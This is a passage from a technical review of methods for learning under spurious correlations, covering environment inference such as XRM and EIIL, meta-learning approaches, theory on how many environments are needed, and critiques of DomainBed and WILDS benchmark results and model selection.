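Most datasets come without environments that expose the spurious cue. Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, point out that the problem is circular, because we need environments to identify spurious correlations but need to know which correlations are spurious to define good environments. Methods that infer environments avoid this circularity by making an extra assumption, usually that an ordinarily trained network will favour the spurious cue.

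Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), which Creager and colleagues introduced in 2020, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model with ERM for a limited time.
2. Hold the model fixed and divide the training examples into two environments so that the model's IRMv1 penalty is as large as possible.
3. Train a new model on these environments with an invariance method.

In the two-bit problem, the reference model is 0.29 × shape + 0.60 × colour. For a single image, the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is negative (−0.10 or −0.21) if colour matches the label and positive (0.40 or 1.68) if it does not. EIIL sums the derivatives within each environment, so the penalty is largest when these two kinds of image are in separate environments. Colour then has a correlation of +1 with the label in one environment and −1 in the other. Step 3 hardly needs an invariance method, because ERM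 with equal weight on the two environments already gives 0.5 × shape.

EIIL fails if the reference model relies more on the stable cue. Suppose colour matched the label on 70% of the training images instead of 85%. ERM would give 0.44 × shape + 0.31 × colour, which follows shape whenever the cues disagree. EIIL would then divide the images by whether shape matches the label, and the model trained on those groups would be 0.4 × colour. Its accuracy on the usual test set would be 10%, compared with 75% for the reference model.

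The reference model also has to stop training at the right time. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this on Waterbirds, measuring accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. ERM reaches 61%. GroupDRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group, reaches 87% if people have labelled the backgrounds. Using groups inferred from training errors gives 79% if the reference model stops at the best moment and 68% without early stopping. A network that trains for too long memorises the unusual images, so its errors no longer identify them.

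To find the best moment, researchers have used validation images with labelled backgrounds. But labelling the backgrounds requires already knowing what the spurious cue is. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) makes the same point about group labels in general. Pezeshki and colleagues add that a small set of such images would be enough to retrain a network's last layer to high worst-group accuracy, without inferring any environments.

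### Twin networks that copy each other's mistakes

Pezeshki and colleagues propose cross-risk minimisation (XRM), which needs no group labels for training or validation:

1. Split the training data at random into two halves and train one network on each.
2. During training, let each network predict the labels of the other's half. Replace the original label with the prediction with probability (p − 1/n) × n/(n − 1), where p is the network's confidence and n the number of classes.
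3. Choose the training settings that leave the most labels changed at the end.
4. Put an example in one environment if either network gets its original label wrong, and in the other environment if both get it right. Divide the validation data in the same way.

With two classes, a prediction with 75% confidence replaces the label half the time. Each network therefore learns from the other's confident mistakes, and both come to rely more on whichever cue they learned early. The table gives worst-group accuracy for GroupDRO with three kinds of grouping.

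| Dataset | Class labels only | Human group labels | XRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 68.6% | 73.4% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Coloured MNIST | 9.9% | 10.1% | 69.7% |
| Average of all seven datasets | 61.6% | 70.1% | 78.1% |

XRM beats human labels on average only because of Coloured MNIST. Without that dataset, XRM averages 79.5% and human labels average 80.1%. XRM doesn't use human labels, so roughly matching them is still a strong result.

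On Coloured MNIST, a model trained to minimise the worst loss over the original environments still relies on colour. XRM instead separates out the digits in unusual colours. Reweighting the resulting groups then reaches 69.4%, almost the same as GroupDRO, so nearly all of the improvement comes from how XRM divides the data. But XRM's groups don't suit every method. On CivilComments, training on equal-sized samples from each group gave 44.6% with XRM's groups and 71.1% with human-annotated ones.

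XRM replaces validation labels with the assumption that confident mistakes on held-out examples reveal a spurious cue. Such mistakes can also mean that the label is wrong, and Pezeshki and colleagues mention a method that uses nearly the same signal to find mislabelled examples. XRM also cannot distinguish a spurious cue from a stable one that is easier to learn. If shape were the dominant cue, the twins would presumably come to rely more on shape, and XRM would fail in the same way as EIIL.

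### Learning which environments to generate

Matymov and colleagues generate environments by altering the data. A transformation has a setting γ, such as an angle of rotation or the strength of a correlation, and each value of γ defines an environment. Their method, Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery (UAED), learns a probability distribution Π over γ while it trains the model. It minimises

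average loss over Π + η × penalty + β × KL(Π ‖ Π₀),

where the penalty can come from IRMv1, V-REx or a similar method. Π₀ is a distribution chosen in advance, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far Π has moved from it. Each training step updates Π with the model fixed, then the model with Π fixed. Matymov and colleagues report higher worst-case accuracy on standard benchmarks, with average accuracy that remains competitive.

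They also prove a bound for losses between 0 and 1. If the test environments follow a distribution whose divergence from Π is at most ρ, the expected loss rises by at most √(ρ/2), apart from sampling error. The bound is 0.1 for ρ = 0.02, but it reaches 1 at ρ = 2 and then guarantees nothing. It also doesn't cover environments that Π never generates.

UAED chooses Π to make the loss and the penalty small, which is a weakness because it favours easy and similar environments. If Π generated only images whose colour matched the label, a model that used colour would have no loss and no V-REx penalty. Only the KL term discourages this, by keeping Π close to Π₀. The choice of transformations matters just as much, since nobody would write one that varies the correlation between colour and label without already suspecting colour.

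*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes checking that at least one input feature in constructed environments carries 0.05 nats of information about which environment an example belongs to (a fair coin flip carries 0.69). Otherwise, the paper's invariance penalty would have nothing to act on. This cannot be a general requirement, because IRMv1 and V-REx can work in the two-bit problem, where neither shape nor colour alone carries any information about the training environment and together they carry about 0.001 nats. Those methods can use the difference between environments in how colour relates to the label.

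### Scoring the update on informative examples

MLDG scores its trial update on an environment not used to compute it. Two methods from 2026 need no environments and instead score the update on examples likely to contradict the spurious cue.

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, begin with active learning, in which a selection rule picks the unlabelled examples that people should label next. Three standard rules drew between 30% and 54% of their choices from minority groups, where the spurious cue predicts the wrong label, compared with 3.6% for random selection. Practitioners usually merge the new examples with the old ones, but a network can easily memorise a few hundred examples among thousands.

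Their method, Cumulative Active Meta-Learning (CAML), keeps each new batch separate. Let L₀ be the loss on the initial labelled data and Lᵢ the loss on the i-th new batch. After n batches, the objective is

Jₙ(θ) = L₀(θ) + Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ − α∇Jᵢ₋₁(θ)), with J₀ = L₀.

CAML uses each batch to score a trial update based on the whole objective up to that point. Like first-order MLDG, it leaves out second derivatives. The experiments started with 4,500 labelled examples and added five batches of 100. These are the minority-group accuracies on Waterbirds.

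| Selection rule | New examples merged with old | CAML |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.8% | 57.8% |
| Lowest confidence | 49.6% | 65.5% |
| BADGE (uncertain and varied examples) | 39.1% | 69.0% |

The largest gain was 29.9 points, with BADGE. The baseline did worse with BADGE than with random selection. On three other datasets, the largest gains were between 14.3 and 27.8 points.

Comparing CAML with the baseline does not separate the effect of the trial update from that of reweighting. In CAML's objective, each batch of 100 new examples counts as much as the initial 4,500, so a new example has 45 times the weight of an old one. The new examples make up 83% of the total weight in CAML and 10% in the baseline. Running CAML with α set to zero and the same weights would show what the trial update adds, but the main experiments do not include this control.

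Reweighting towards minority examples cannot explain all of CAML's gains, though, because CAML still gained 14 points on Waterbirds with random selection, which hardly changes the share of minority examples. On Dominoes, a dataset that pairs photographs with digits, the gain with random selection was only 3.7 points. CAML also gained 6.9 points on CIFAR-100, an ordinary image dataset with no planted cue, so part of CAML's benefit may have little to do with spurious correlations.

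Chew and Wang ran their ablations only on Dominoes with BADGE. CAML's advantage grew with stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights), with more rounds, and with a larger share of minority examples in each batch. We would expect the last of these if the method mainly makes better use of minority data.

Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *HSFM*, start from a network already trained with ERM and change only its final linear classifier. They take a small set of training images, 16 per class on Waterbirds, and treat the network's internal features for these images as adjustable numbers. The method then repeats four steps:

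1. Find the validation images with the highest loss, 64 per class on Waterbirds. These form the hard set.
2. Train a trial copy of the classifier on the adjustable features for several steps, 15 on Waterbirds.
3. Measure the copy's loss on the hard set and change the features to reduce it. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
4. Train the actual classifier on the changed features.

The baseline closest to HSFM is DFR, which retrains the final classifier on validation data with equal numbers of examples from each group. DFR uses group labels for training, while HSFM uses them only to choose its settings. The figures below are worst-group accuracies.

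| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Dominoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.6% | 30.6% | 64.1% | 78.6% |
| DFR | 92.3% | 88.3% | 72.8% | 90.0% |
| HSFM | 93.1% | 89.2% | 77.2% | 90.4% |

On Waterbirds, only 240 of the 4,756 training images show a bird against the unusual background, compared with 599 of the 1,199 validation images. The background therefore does not predict the label in the validation set, so using it does not help a classifier fit that set. DFR gets within a point of HSFM by training on such data directly, so most of the improvement over ERM probably comes from the data. CelebA is a better test of the hard set because blond men are as rare among blond people in its validation data as in its training data. Even there, HSFM leads DFR by less than one point.

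The larger lead on MetaShift should be interpreted differently, because HSFM and DFR both adapt to labelled data from the test environment. The task is to tell cats from dogs. The training images show the animals on sofas, beds, benches and bikes, while all 81 validation images and all the test images show them with shelves. HSFM makes better use of this small validation sample than DFR does.

The ablations varied the number of classifier updates and the number of adjustable examples. Accuracy on Waterbirds was high with ten or more updates but much lower with one or five. On CelebA it peaked at 250 adjustable examples. Neither ablation trains the classifier directly on the hard set to test whether adjusting the features is necessary. When Yazdan Parast and colleagues converted the adjusted features back into images, waterbirds on water had become waterbirds on land. In effect, HSFM uses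 real minority examples to guide the creation of new ones. Neither HSFM nor CAML checks whether a cue has the same relation to the label across environments, so their results are evidence for using minority data well but not for learning invariance.

### Environments drawn at random or by an adversary

How many environments a method needs depends on how they arise. Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear result requires more training environments than spurious features and assumes that the environments differ in a generic way. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) assumes that training and test environments are drawn independently from the same distribution of environments, and that some classifier in the set under consideration has an error below τ − α in all of them. It makes no assumption about features. The goal is a classifier whose error is at most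 τ in nearly every new environment.

The number of environments needed depends on what they call the domain shattering dimension, d. It is the size of the largest collection of environments for which every way of splitting the collection in two has a matching classifier, with error below τ − α on one part and above τ on the other. Their learner picks the classifier whose worst error over the n training environments is lowest. With probability 1 − δ and enough data from each environment, the share of new environments where it exceeds τ is at most a constant times

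(d log² n + log(1/δ)) / n.

A lower bound matches the upper bound up to the logarithmic factor, after a few environments are added to the family. In addition, d is at most proportional to log(1/α) times the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is. For neural networks, this worst-case limit is far above the three training environments of PACS, though d can be much smaller if the environments are similar.

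Suppose the only candidates for Coloured MNIST are the shape rule and the colour rule, with τ = 0.30 and α = 0.04. Two rules cannot match all four splits of a pair of environments, so d is 1. If colour is reversed in 10% of environments, the learner will choose shape as soon as it has seen one of them. It needs 29 environments for a 95% chance of seeing one, and with two environments the chance is 19%. If every environment in the distribution resembled the two training sets, colour would be the right choice by this standard, because the theory covers a reversal only if the distribution includes it.

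Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, let an adversary choose the environments rather than assuming they are drawn at random. Their example is a diagnostic tool developed at large hospitals for use in rural areas. If all the hospitals serve identical populations, their data may contain no information about a different population, so no absolute guarantee is possible. They instead require the learner to do about as well as the worst classifier whose error is at most β in every training environment. In Coloured MNIST with β = 0.26, the colour rule's error is within this limit in every training environment, so the guarantee allows a test error of 90%.

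For k training environments and classifiers of VC dimension v, this goal requires on the order of k × v labelled examples. If the comparison also includes classifiers that fail in 1% of the environments, the number of labelled examples required no longer grows with k. This reduces only the number of labels needed. When environments are random draws, the number of environments still has to grow with the shattering dimension.

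### A fixed target with a few labels

Kostin and colleagues study linear regression with one fixed target environment and a few labelled examples from it. They assume a list of candidate feature sets, which may come from partial causal knowledge. They train one model per feature set on the training environments, then use the target labels to discard models that do clearly worse than a model trained on the target data alone. They combine the remaining models, reject any that are far from the combination, and repeat.

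The number of labels needed depends on Δ, the difference in target error between the best candidate and the second best. About 1/Δ labels are enough to choose between two candidates, as long as the best one is accurate enough and the sample exceeds a minimum that grows with the number of features. With far fewer than 1/Δ labels, no algorithm can reliably bring its excess error below Δ/8.

In the four-variable example, the stable regression on X₁, X₂ and X₄ beats the full regression only when t is above about 1.22. At t = 3, the stable regression has an error of 0.50 and the full regression 1.33, and 1/Δ is 1.2, where Δ is the difference between the errors. At t = 1.3, the errors are 0.50 and 0.52, and 1/Δ is 47. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful for large shifts, where a few labels are enough to show which model is better. For small shifts, requiring invariance increases the error.

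This is more encouraging than the worst-case result in *Rural Readiness*, where a small labelled sample from the target does not reduce the source data needed. The results differ because Kostin and colleagues assume a linear model and a list of candidates that includes a good one.

### When more environments remove useful features

*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran et al., 2026) argues that requiring invariance across more environments can reduce accuracy. The paper considers representations Z whose distribution, given the label Y, must be the same in every environment. Each new environment adds constraints and removes none, so the maximum information Z can carry about Y either stays the same or falls. This argument assumes that each representation carries a fixed amount of information about Y, but adding environments also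 changes the data on which that amount would be measured.

The theorem does not show whether the lost information was useful. When a second environment shows that colour is unstable, removing colour lowers the information about the training labels, as intended. The loss is harmful if a feature is reliable in the test environment and in some but not all training environments. Nguyen and colleagues assume that such features are common. They do not assume that environments are random draws, but they do require a new environment to share features with some group of the training environments.

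The MESSI method uses six small networks called experts and a router that decides how much each contributes to a prediction. It aligns an expert's features for a class only between environments in which the router uses that expert for that class. MESSI was compared on rotated and coloured digits with CORAL, which aligns features across all environments. The total amount of training data stayed fixed as the number of environments grew.

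| Method | Best accuracy | Accuracy with the most environments |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL, weakest alignment | 72.0% | 69.4% |
| CORAL, strongest alignment | 67.7% | 59.8% |
| MESSI | 75.3% | 73.5% |

The drop was larger when alignment was stronger, which supports the argument. But as the number of environments grew, each one also contributed less data, which may have caused part of the drop. This comparison has no ERM baseline to show how large that part was.

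In tests on PACS with a fixed architecture, accuracy was 89.1% without alignment, 87.1% with alignment across all environments and 87.0% with alignment between randomly chosen ones. Selective alignment alone reached 89.0%. The full method, which adds terms that make the router choose experts decisively and use them all about equally, reached 90.9%. These results suggest that aligning all environments can lower accuracy, but selective alignment outperformed no alignment only when combined with the router terms.

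## How benchmarks and model selection change the measured gains

Published scores for the same method on nearly the same data can differ widely. Arjovsky and colleagues reported 66.9% for IRMv1 on the reversed colours of Coloured MNIST. In DomainBed, a public test suite for domain generalisation, IRM scores 51.8% on Coloured MNIST, slightly below ERM. The two figures come from different ways of choosing settings and averaging results, which often affect scores more than the choice of method does.

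### DomainBed and its equal budgets

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed because earlier papers had used different datasets and tuning procedures, and some did not say how they chose their settings. Its first release has seven image datasets and nine algorithms, including ERM, IRM and MLDG. In each experiment, one environment serves as the test set and the others as training data. Every algorithm gets 20 random draws of its settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, and a fixed rule picks one of the 20 resulting models. They ran the whole study three times with new draws, starting weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in total. The error margins therefore include chance variation from both the search for settings and training.

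An equal number of draws favours methods with few settings. IRM has two more settings than ERM: a penalty weight, which the search varied from 0.1 to 100,000, and the number of steps before the full penalty applies. Twenty draws cover only a small share of their combinations. For MLDG, the search varied the weight β of the meta-loss, but the list of settings includes no separate inner step size α, so the search may have missed the large inner steps that changed the solution in the two-bit model.

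Shi and colleagues later ran Fish on DomainBed five times and compared its results with the published figures for the other methods. All the results below use training-domain validation, which chooses settings with held-out data from the training environments.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | MLDG | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 52.0% | 51.8% | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 97.9% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
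| VLCS | 77.4% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| PACS | 85.7% | 84.4% | 84.8% | 85.5% |
| OfficeHome | 67.5% | 66.6% | 68.2% | 68.6% |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 47.9% | 46.1% | 45.1% |
| DomainNet | 41.2% | 35.7% | 41.8% | 42.7% |
| Average | 67.0% | 66.0% | 66.8% | 67.1% |

The seven figures above the last row average 67.04% for Fish and 67.00% for ERM, so Fish's lead is even smaller than the last row shows. IRM's lower average comes mostly from DomainNet, a collection of images in six styles, from photographs to quick sketches. Fish gained 1.5 points over ERM there, well beyond the standard errors of 0.2, and 1.1 points on OfficeHome, but lost 2.1 on Terra Incognita. MLDG also gained on DomainNet and OfficeHome and lost on Terra Incognita. DomainNet and OfficeHome mainly test changes in visual style, so these gains are evidence about how the methods handle unfamiliar appearances, not about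 how they handle cues whose relationship to the label reverses.

MLDG's early gains did not carry over to stronger networks. With AlexNet, MLDG reached 70.0% accuracy on PACS, compared with 67.2% for pooled training (ERM). DomainBed uses ResNet-50, a newer and stronger network, and augments the data with random crops, flips and colour changes. In that setup, ERM reaches 85.7% and MLDG 84.8%. The stronger network and augmentation added more than 14 points to both methods and removed MLDG's lead.

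### Three ways to choose a model

DomainBed reports results under three selection rules:

- Training-domain validation picks the model that is most accurate on held-out images from the training environments. This assumes that the test data resemble the training data.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation omits each training environment in turn, measures accuracy on the omitted one, and retrains on all of them with the settings that did best on average. This assumes that the training and test environments come from one distribution of environments.
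- Test-domain validation, or oracle selection, picks the model that is most accurate on held-out images from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid benchmark, and they limit it to one look at each of the 20 finished models.

The table shows the averages over all seven datasets.

| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | MLDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 66.0% | 66.8% |
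| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.2% |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.1% |

A different method ranks first under each model-selection rule. But IRM leads under test-domain validation only because of Coloured MNIST, where it scores 70.2% and ERM scores 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM averages 1.8 points less than ERM.

### Why the Coloured MNIST scores are so low

All ten methods in the Fish comparison score between 51.5% and 52.0% on Coloured MNIST under training-domain validation. Each score is the average of three experiments, each with a different colour setting held out for testing.

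| Method and selection rule | Colour wrong 10% | Colour wrong 20% | Colour wrong 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, training-domain | 72.7% | 73.2% | 10.0% |
| IRM, training-domain | 72.0% | 73.2% | 10.1% |
| MLDG, training-domain | 71.4% | 73.3% | 10.0% |
| ERM, test-domain | 72.3% | 73.1% | 30.0% |
| IRM, test-domain | 72.7% | 72.8% | 65.2% |
| MLDG, test-domain | 71.2% | 73.6% | 30.4% |

The first two columns are easy for every method because the training data then includes the reversed colours. With the 20% setting held out, for example, colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other, so it is useless in the pooled data and even ERM learns to use shape.

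The third column is the standard test, and training-domain validation makes a high score on it almost impossible. On held-out training images, a model that uses colour is about 85% accurate and one that uses shape is at most 75%. Selecting by validation accuracy therefore discards a model that ignores colour, even if one of the 20 has learned to do so. Always choosing the cue that is most accurate in training would give 75%, 75% and 10%, an average of 53.3%. All the methods come close to this, so their nearly identical scores do not show that they learn the same thing.

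Both rules chose from the same 20 IRM training runs, but test-domain validation picked a model with 65.2% accuracy on the reversed colours, while training-domain validation picked one with 10.1%. DomainBed thus roughly reproduces the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues originally reported for IRM, but only when it selects models using test accuracy, as they did, which would not be available in practice.

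Test-domain validation also raised ERM from 10.0% to 30.0%. ERM has no mechanism for invariance, so this 20-point gain came from model selection alone. MLDG reached a similar 30.4%, so the search found no MLDG model that had stopped using colour. This agrees with the two-bit calculation, in which a small cross-environment step hardly changes the ERM solution. MMD, which matches the distribution of features across environments, reached 50.2%, about the same as random guessing.

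Leave-one-domain-out validation does not solve the problem on Coloured MNIST. There are only two training environments, so holding one out leaves a single environment, in which no method can tell a stable cue from an unstable one. If the test environment has the reversed colours, using colour improves accuracy in both training environments, and ERM, IRM and MLDG all score about 10%. If one of the training environments has the reversed colours, a model trained on one usually fails on the other. Validation then favours settings with which the model learns very little, and most methods score near 50%.

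Held-out training data contain the information needed to choose shape, but averaging accuracy across environments discards it. The accuracy of colour differs by ten points between the two training environments, while that of shape is the same in both. A rule that discarded models whose accuracy differed by more than three points between the environments, then chose the most accurate of the rest, would choose shape without any test data. This rule applies the V-REx idea to model selection, so, like V-REx, it would fail where labels are noisier in some environments than in others. Meta-IRM's stopping rule is similar in that it requires nearly equal validation losses.

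*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that choosing models by a measure of conditional independence worked better than choosing by validation accuracy. This supports Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's main recommendation that anyone who proposes an algorithm should also specify how to select its settings. Selection requires assumptions about the test data, just as training does, so it is inconsistent to train for invariance and then select models as if the test data resembled the training data.

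### Fish on WILDS

WILDS uses real-world environments, such as hospitals, countries and camera sites. Most of its datasets include validation environments that differ from both the training and test environments. Shi and colleagues tested Fish on six WILDS datasets using the benchmark's model selection rules. They compared it with published ERM results and with their own ERM runs.

| Dataset and measure | ERM, published | ERM, rerun | Fish |
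|---|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap, correlation with measured wealth | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Camelyon17, average accuracy | 70.3% | 70.5% | 74.7% |
| FMoW (land use from satellite images), worst region | 32.8% | 30.9% | 34.6% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 56.0% | 58.1% | 72.8% |
| iWildCam (animal photographs), macro F1 | 31.0 | 25.1 | 22.0 |
| Amazon reviews, reviewer at the 10th percentile | 53.8% | 53.3% | 53.3% |

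The Fish paper's results come from three runs per dataset, or ten for Camelyon17. Its main table gives a spread of ±0.0 for several Fish results and ±0.07 for Fish on Camelyon17, while the appendix gives ±6.0 for the latter. The main table may list spreads as fractions and accuracies as percentages. The average scores also differ between the main table and the appendix, which gives Fish 74.2% on CivilComments and 79.5% on Camelyon17. WILDS changed its data splits around that time, which may explain some of the differences.

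On every dataset except PovertyMap, Fish started from a model already trained with ERM. On Camelyon17, its accuracy depended heavily on how much training that model had received. Fish reached 79.1% from a model that had seen 10% of the data, 64.6% from one that had seen half, and 63.5% from one trained to convergence. Only the first result beats ERM, and it has a standard deviation of 12.3 points. Shi and colleagues give only test accuracies in this comparison. If they used those accuracies to choose the starting point, the gain on Camelyon17 depends partly on test data.

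Choosing the method that did best at the validation hospital would not have selected Fish either. In the appendix results, CORAL did best there, followed by IRM, ERM and Fish, but the order of these four was reversed at the test hospital.

| Method on Camelyon17 | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 86.3% | 59.2% |
| IRM | 86.2% | 60.9% |
| ERM, published | 84.3% | 73.3% |
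| ERM, rerun | 84.1% | 70.5% |
| Fish | 82.5% | 79.5% |

Choosing a method by its performance at the validation hospital would have meant picking CORAL, which did worst at the test hospital. One extra environment is evidently not enough to predict performance in another.

The largest gain is on CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments without treating the mention of a demographic group as a sign of toxicity. The score is the lowest accuracy among 16 groups, which consist of the toxic and the non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities. Fish used the same 16 groups as its environments, drawing five groups per round and taking one minibatch from each. If it drew all groups equally often, it gave rare groups far more weight than ERM does.

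Methods that only rebalance the groups are therefore a better comparison. Simple reweighting scored 66.2% and GroupDRO 69.1%, so up to 13 of Fish's 17 points over ERM could come from rebalancing. Fish still had the highest worst-group accuracy, and its average accuracy in the appendix was 91.4%, compared with 88.9% for reweighting and 92.2% for ERM. But these groups are unusual environments because all the comments in a group have the same label, so a classifier could fit any one group perfectly by always predicting that label. It is unclear how gradient agreement between such groups relates to invariance. Shi and colleagues did not report results for their random-grouping control on this dataset.

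Fish's nine-point loss to ERM on iWildCam also depends on the baseline, and shrinks to about three points against the rerun ERM. The loss is in macro F1, which averages a score over species and so gives rare animals as much weight as common ones. On overall accuracy, Fish was level with ERM or slightly ahead, which suggests that it did worse on rare species. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to the large number of environments, 324 camera sites. This cannot be the whole explanation, because CORAL also uses the environments and scored 32.8, more than ERM.

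### Batch size and the choice of test colours

Zhang and colleagues, who developed BLOC-IRM, found that two routine choices affect comparisons of penalty methods even on the same dataset. The first is batch size. Most IRM papers had followed Arjovsky and colleagues in computing each gradient on all 50,000 training images of Coloured MNIST, which removes the random noise that can help training escape poor solutions.

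| Method | Full batch | Batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.1% | 68.3% |
| IRMv0 | 65.4% | 68.4% |
| IRM-Game | 65.7% | 67.7% |
| V-REx | 67.4% | 68.4% |
| Bayesian IRM | 67.9% | 68.7% |
| SparseIRM | 67.7% | 68.8% |
| Fishr | 67.9% | 68.7% |
| Average | 67.0% | 68.4% |

Small batches raised IRMv1 by 1.2 points. With full batches, the best of the newer methods beat IRMv1 by only 0.8 points. IRMv0, which had looked like the weakest method, matched the others. Three techniques designed to improve large-batch training also helped, but the best of them raised the average to only 67.6%.

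The second choice is the test environment. On the usual test, where colour indicates the wrong label 90% of the time, IRM-Game did best with full batches, followed by Fishr and then IRMv1. When colour was wrong less than 40% of the time, the order reversed. IRM-Game therefore did best in the one environment that papers usually report because its errors hurt accuracy less there, not because it was more invariant than the others.

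Zhang and colleagues tested each model in 19 environments, in which colour indicated the wrong label between 5% and 95% of the time. They reported the average accuracy and the gap between the best and worst environments. A model that uses only colour should average 50% with a gap of 90 points, and ERM came close, with an average of 49.2% and a gap of 90.7 points. The gap was 8.8 points for full-batch IRM-Game and 3.4 for full-batch IRMv1. With small batches, these gaps fell to 1.7 and 2.0 points respectively. The average is needed alongside the gap because a model that ignores its input has no gap, even though it predicts poorly.

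### Whether the benchmarks test for spurious correlation

DomainBed's results could mean that invariance methods do not work, or that most of its datasets do not need them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in every DomainBed dataset except Coloured MNIST, the environment changes the images but probably not how they relate to their labels. They also question whether anyone should expect a network that has seen only photographs to recognise cartoons, when a small labelled set of cartoons would be easy to collect.

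*Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a benchmark with adjustable spurious correlations, makes a similar criticism of WILDS. In FMoW, the mix of labels differs between Africa and other regions, but the test images differ from the training images mainly in being several years newer, and the correlation between region and label does not reverse. Waterbirds and CelebA contain strong spurious cues but have no unseen test environment.

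In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen and colleagues argue that ERM succeeds on popular benchmarks because their test sets contain no harmful change in a spurious correlation. A model can then use the spurious cue without losing accuracy, and better training accuracy carries over to the test. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states that a reliable test requires the non-causal cues to reverse, or become sufficiently weak relative to noise, outside the training distribution.

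In their later work on aggregation, Salaudeen and colleagues argue that averaging over a mixed test set can hide the harm from spurious correlations. They therefore reject the inference that, if training and test accuracy rise together on data from real hospitals and cameras, harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice and ERM is usually the right choice.

On Coloured MNIST, a model that predicts from colour can have higher average test accuracy than one that predicts from shape, even if it is usually wrong when the link between colour and label is reversed. Suppose this link is reversed in one test image in ten and the rest resemble the training data. The colour rule is then 77.5% accurate and the shape rule 75%, so the model that was better in training is also better at test. On the reversed images alone, the colour rule is 10% accurate and the shape rule 75%. The colour rule has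 the higher average accuracy until more than 13% of the test images are reversed.

Salaudeen and colleagues found and released such subsets, some of them large, by searching standard benchmarks for examples on which the usual relation breaks down. The relation also breaks down for models that were not used in the search, which matters because the subsets were chosen to show that breakdown. Running MLDG and Fish on these subsets would be a more relevant test than another average over PACS.

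Planting a strong correlation does not guarantee a large gain over ERM. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that specialised methods beat ERM significantly only when the planted correlation was extreme and ERM did worse than chance at test. Even then, they performed far below ERM trained on data without the planted correlation.

Nastl and Hardt asked in the title of a 2024 paper whether causal predictors generalise better to new domains. In the four-variable example from Kostin and colleagues, the answer depends on the size of the shift. A regression on the two causes of Y has a squared error of 1 for any shift t, while a regression on all four variables has a squared error of 1/3 + t²/9. The causal regression is better only when t exceeds about 2.4 standard deviations of the noise, so a benchmark with smaller shifts would favour the full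 regression.

### Results with pretrained models

Most of the DomainBed networks start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A newer comparison in *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of network and also selects models with data from the training environments.

| Method | PACS, 2020 | PACS, 2025 | OfficeHome, 2020 | OfficeHome, 2025 |
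|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.7% | 84.2% | 67.5% | 67.6% |
| IRM | 84.4% | 83.5% | 66.6% | 64.3% |
| MLDG | 84.8% | 84.9% | 68.2% | 66.8% |

In the 2020 results, MLDG scored below ERM on PACS and above it on OfficeHome; the 2025 results reversed both rankings. All four differences are less than one point, smaller than the change in the ERM baseline on PACS between the two papers. The figures in the 2025 table also don't all come from the same tuning procedure. MetaReg's accuracies on the four PACS styles match, to the decimal, those that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz collected from earlier publications.

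The best methods in the 2025 comparison instead preserve pretrained features. Wei and colleagues train the network to keep its features close to those of the original pretrained model, while also bringing together images of the same class from different environments. This reached 89.1% on PACS and 73.5% on OfficeHome. MIRO, an earlier method, reached 88.4% and 72.4%. On these datasets, preserving pretrained features helped by four to six points, far more than the cross-environment step in MLDG. But the environments again differ mostly in visual style, and pretrained features could contain spurious cues of their own.

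Evidence about much larger models is limited. The largest model in the original papers on MLDG, Fish and meta-IRM was BERT, a language model from 2018, which Shi and colleagues used for CivilComments and the Amazon reviews. None of the three papers tested a modern large language model or a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training. Cheng and colleagues did related work on reasoning in language models, but their method shrinks gradients that vary between subjects and makes no trial update.

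Results on small networks may not hold for larger ones. When Zhang and colleagues widened the layers of their Coloured MNIST network beyond the usual 390 units, nearly every IRM method lost accuracy. A larger network can memorise its training examples more easily, which leaves the penalty with little effect. Second derivatives also take more computation as the model grows, so Fish, which avoids them, would be easier to try on large networks than MLDG or meta-IRM.

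Scale alone has not solved the problem of spurious cues. The vision-language models tested in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* still made many errors attributable to them. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Olawale Salaudeen criticises the assumption that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in deployment.

### What a convincing test would contain

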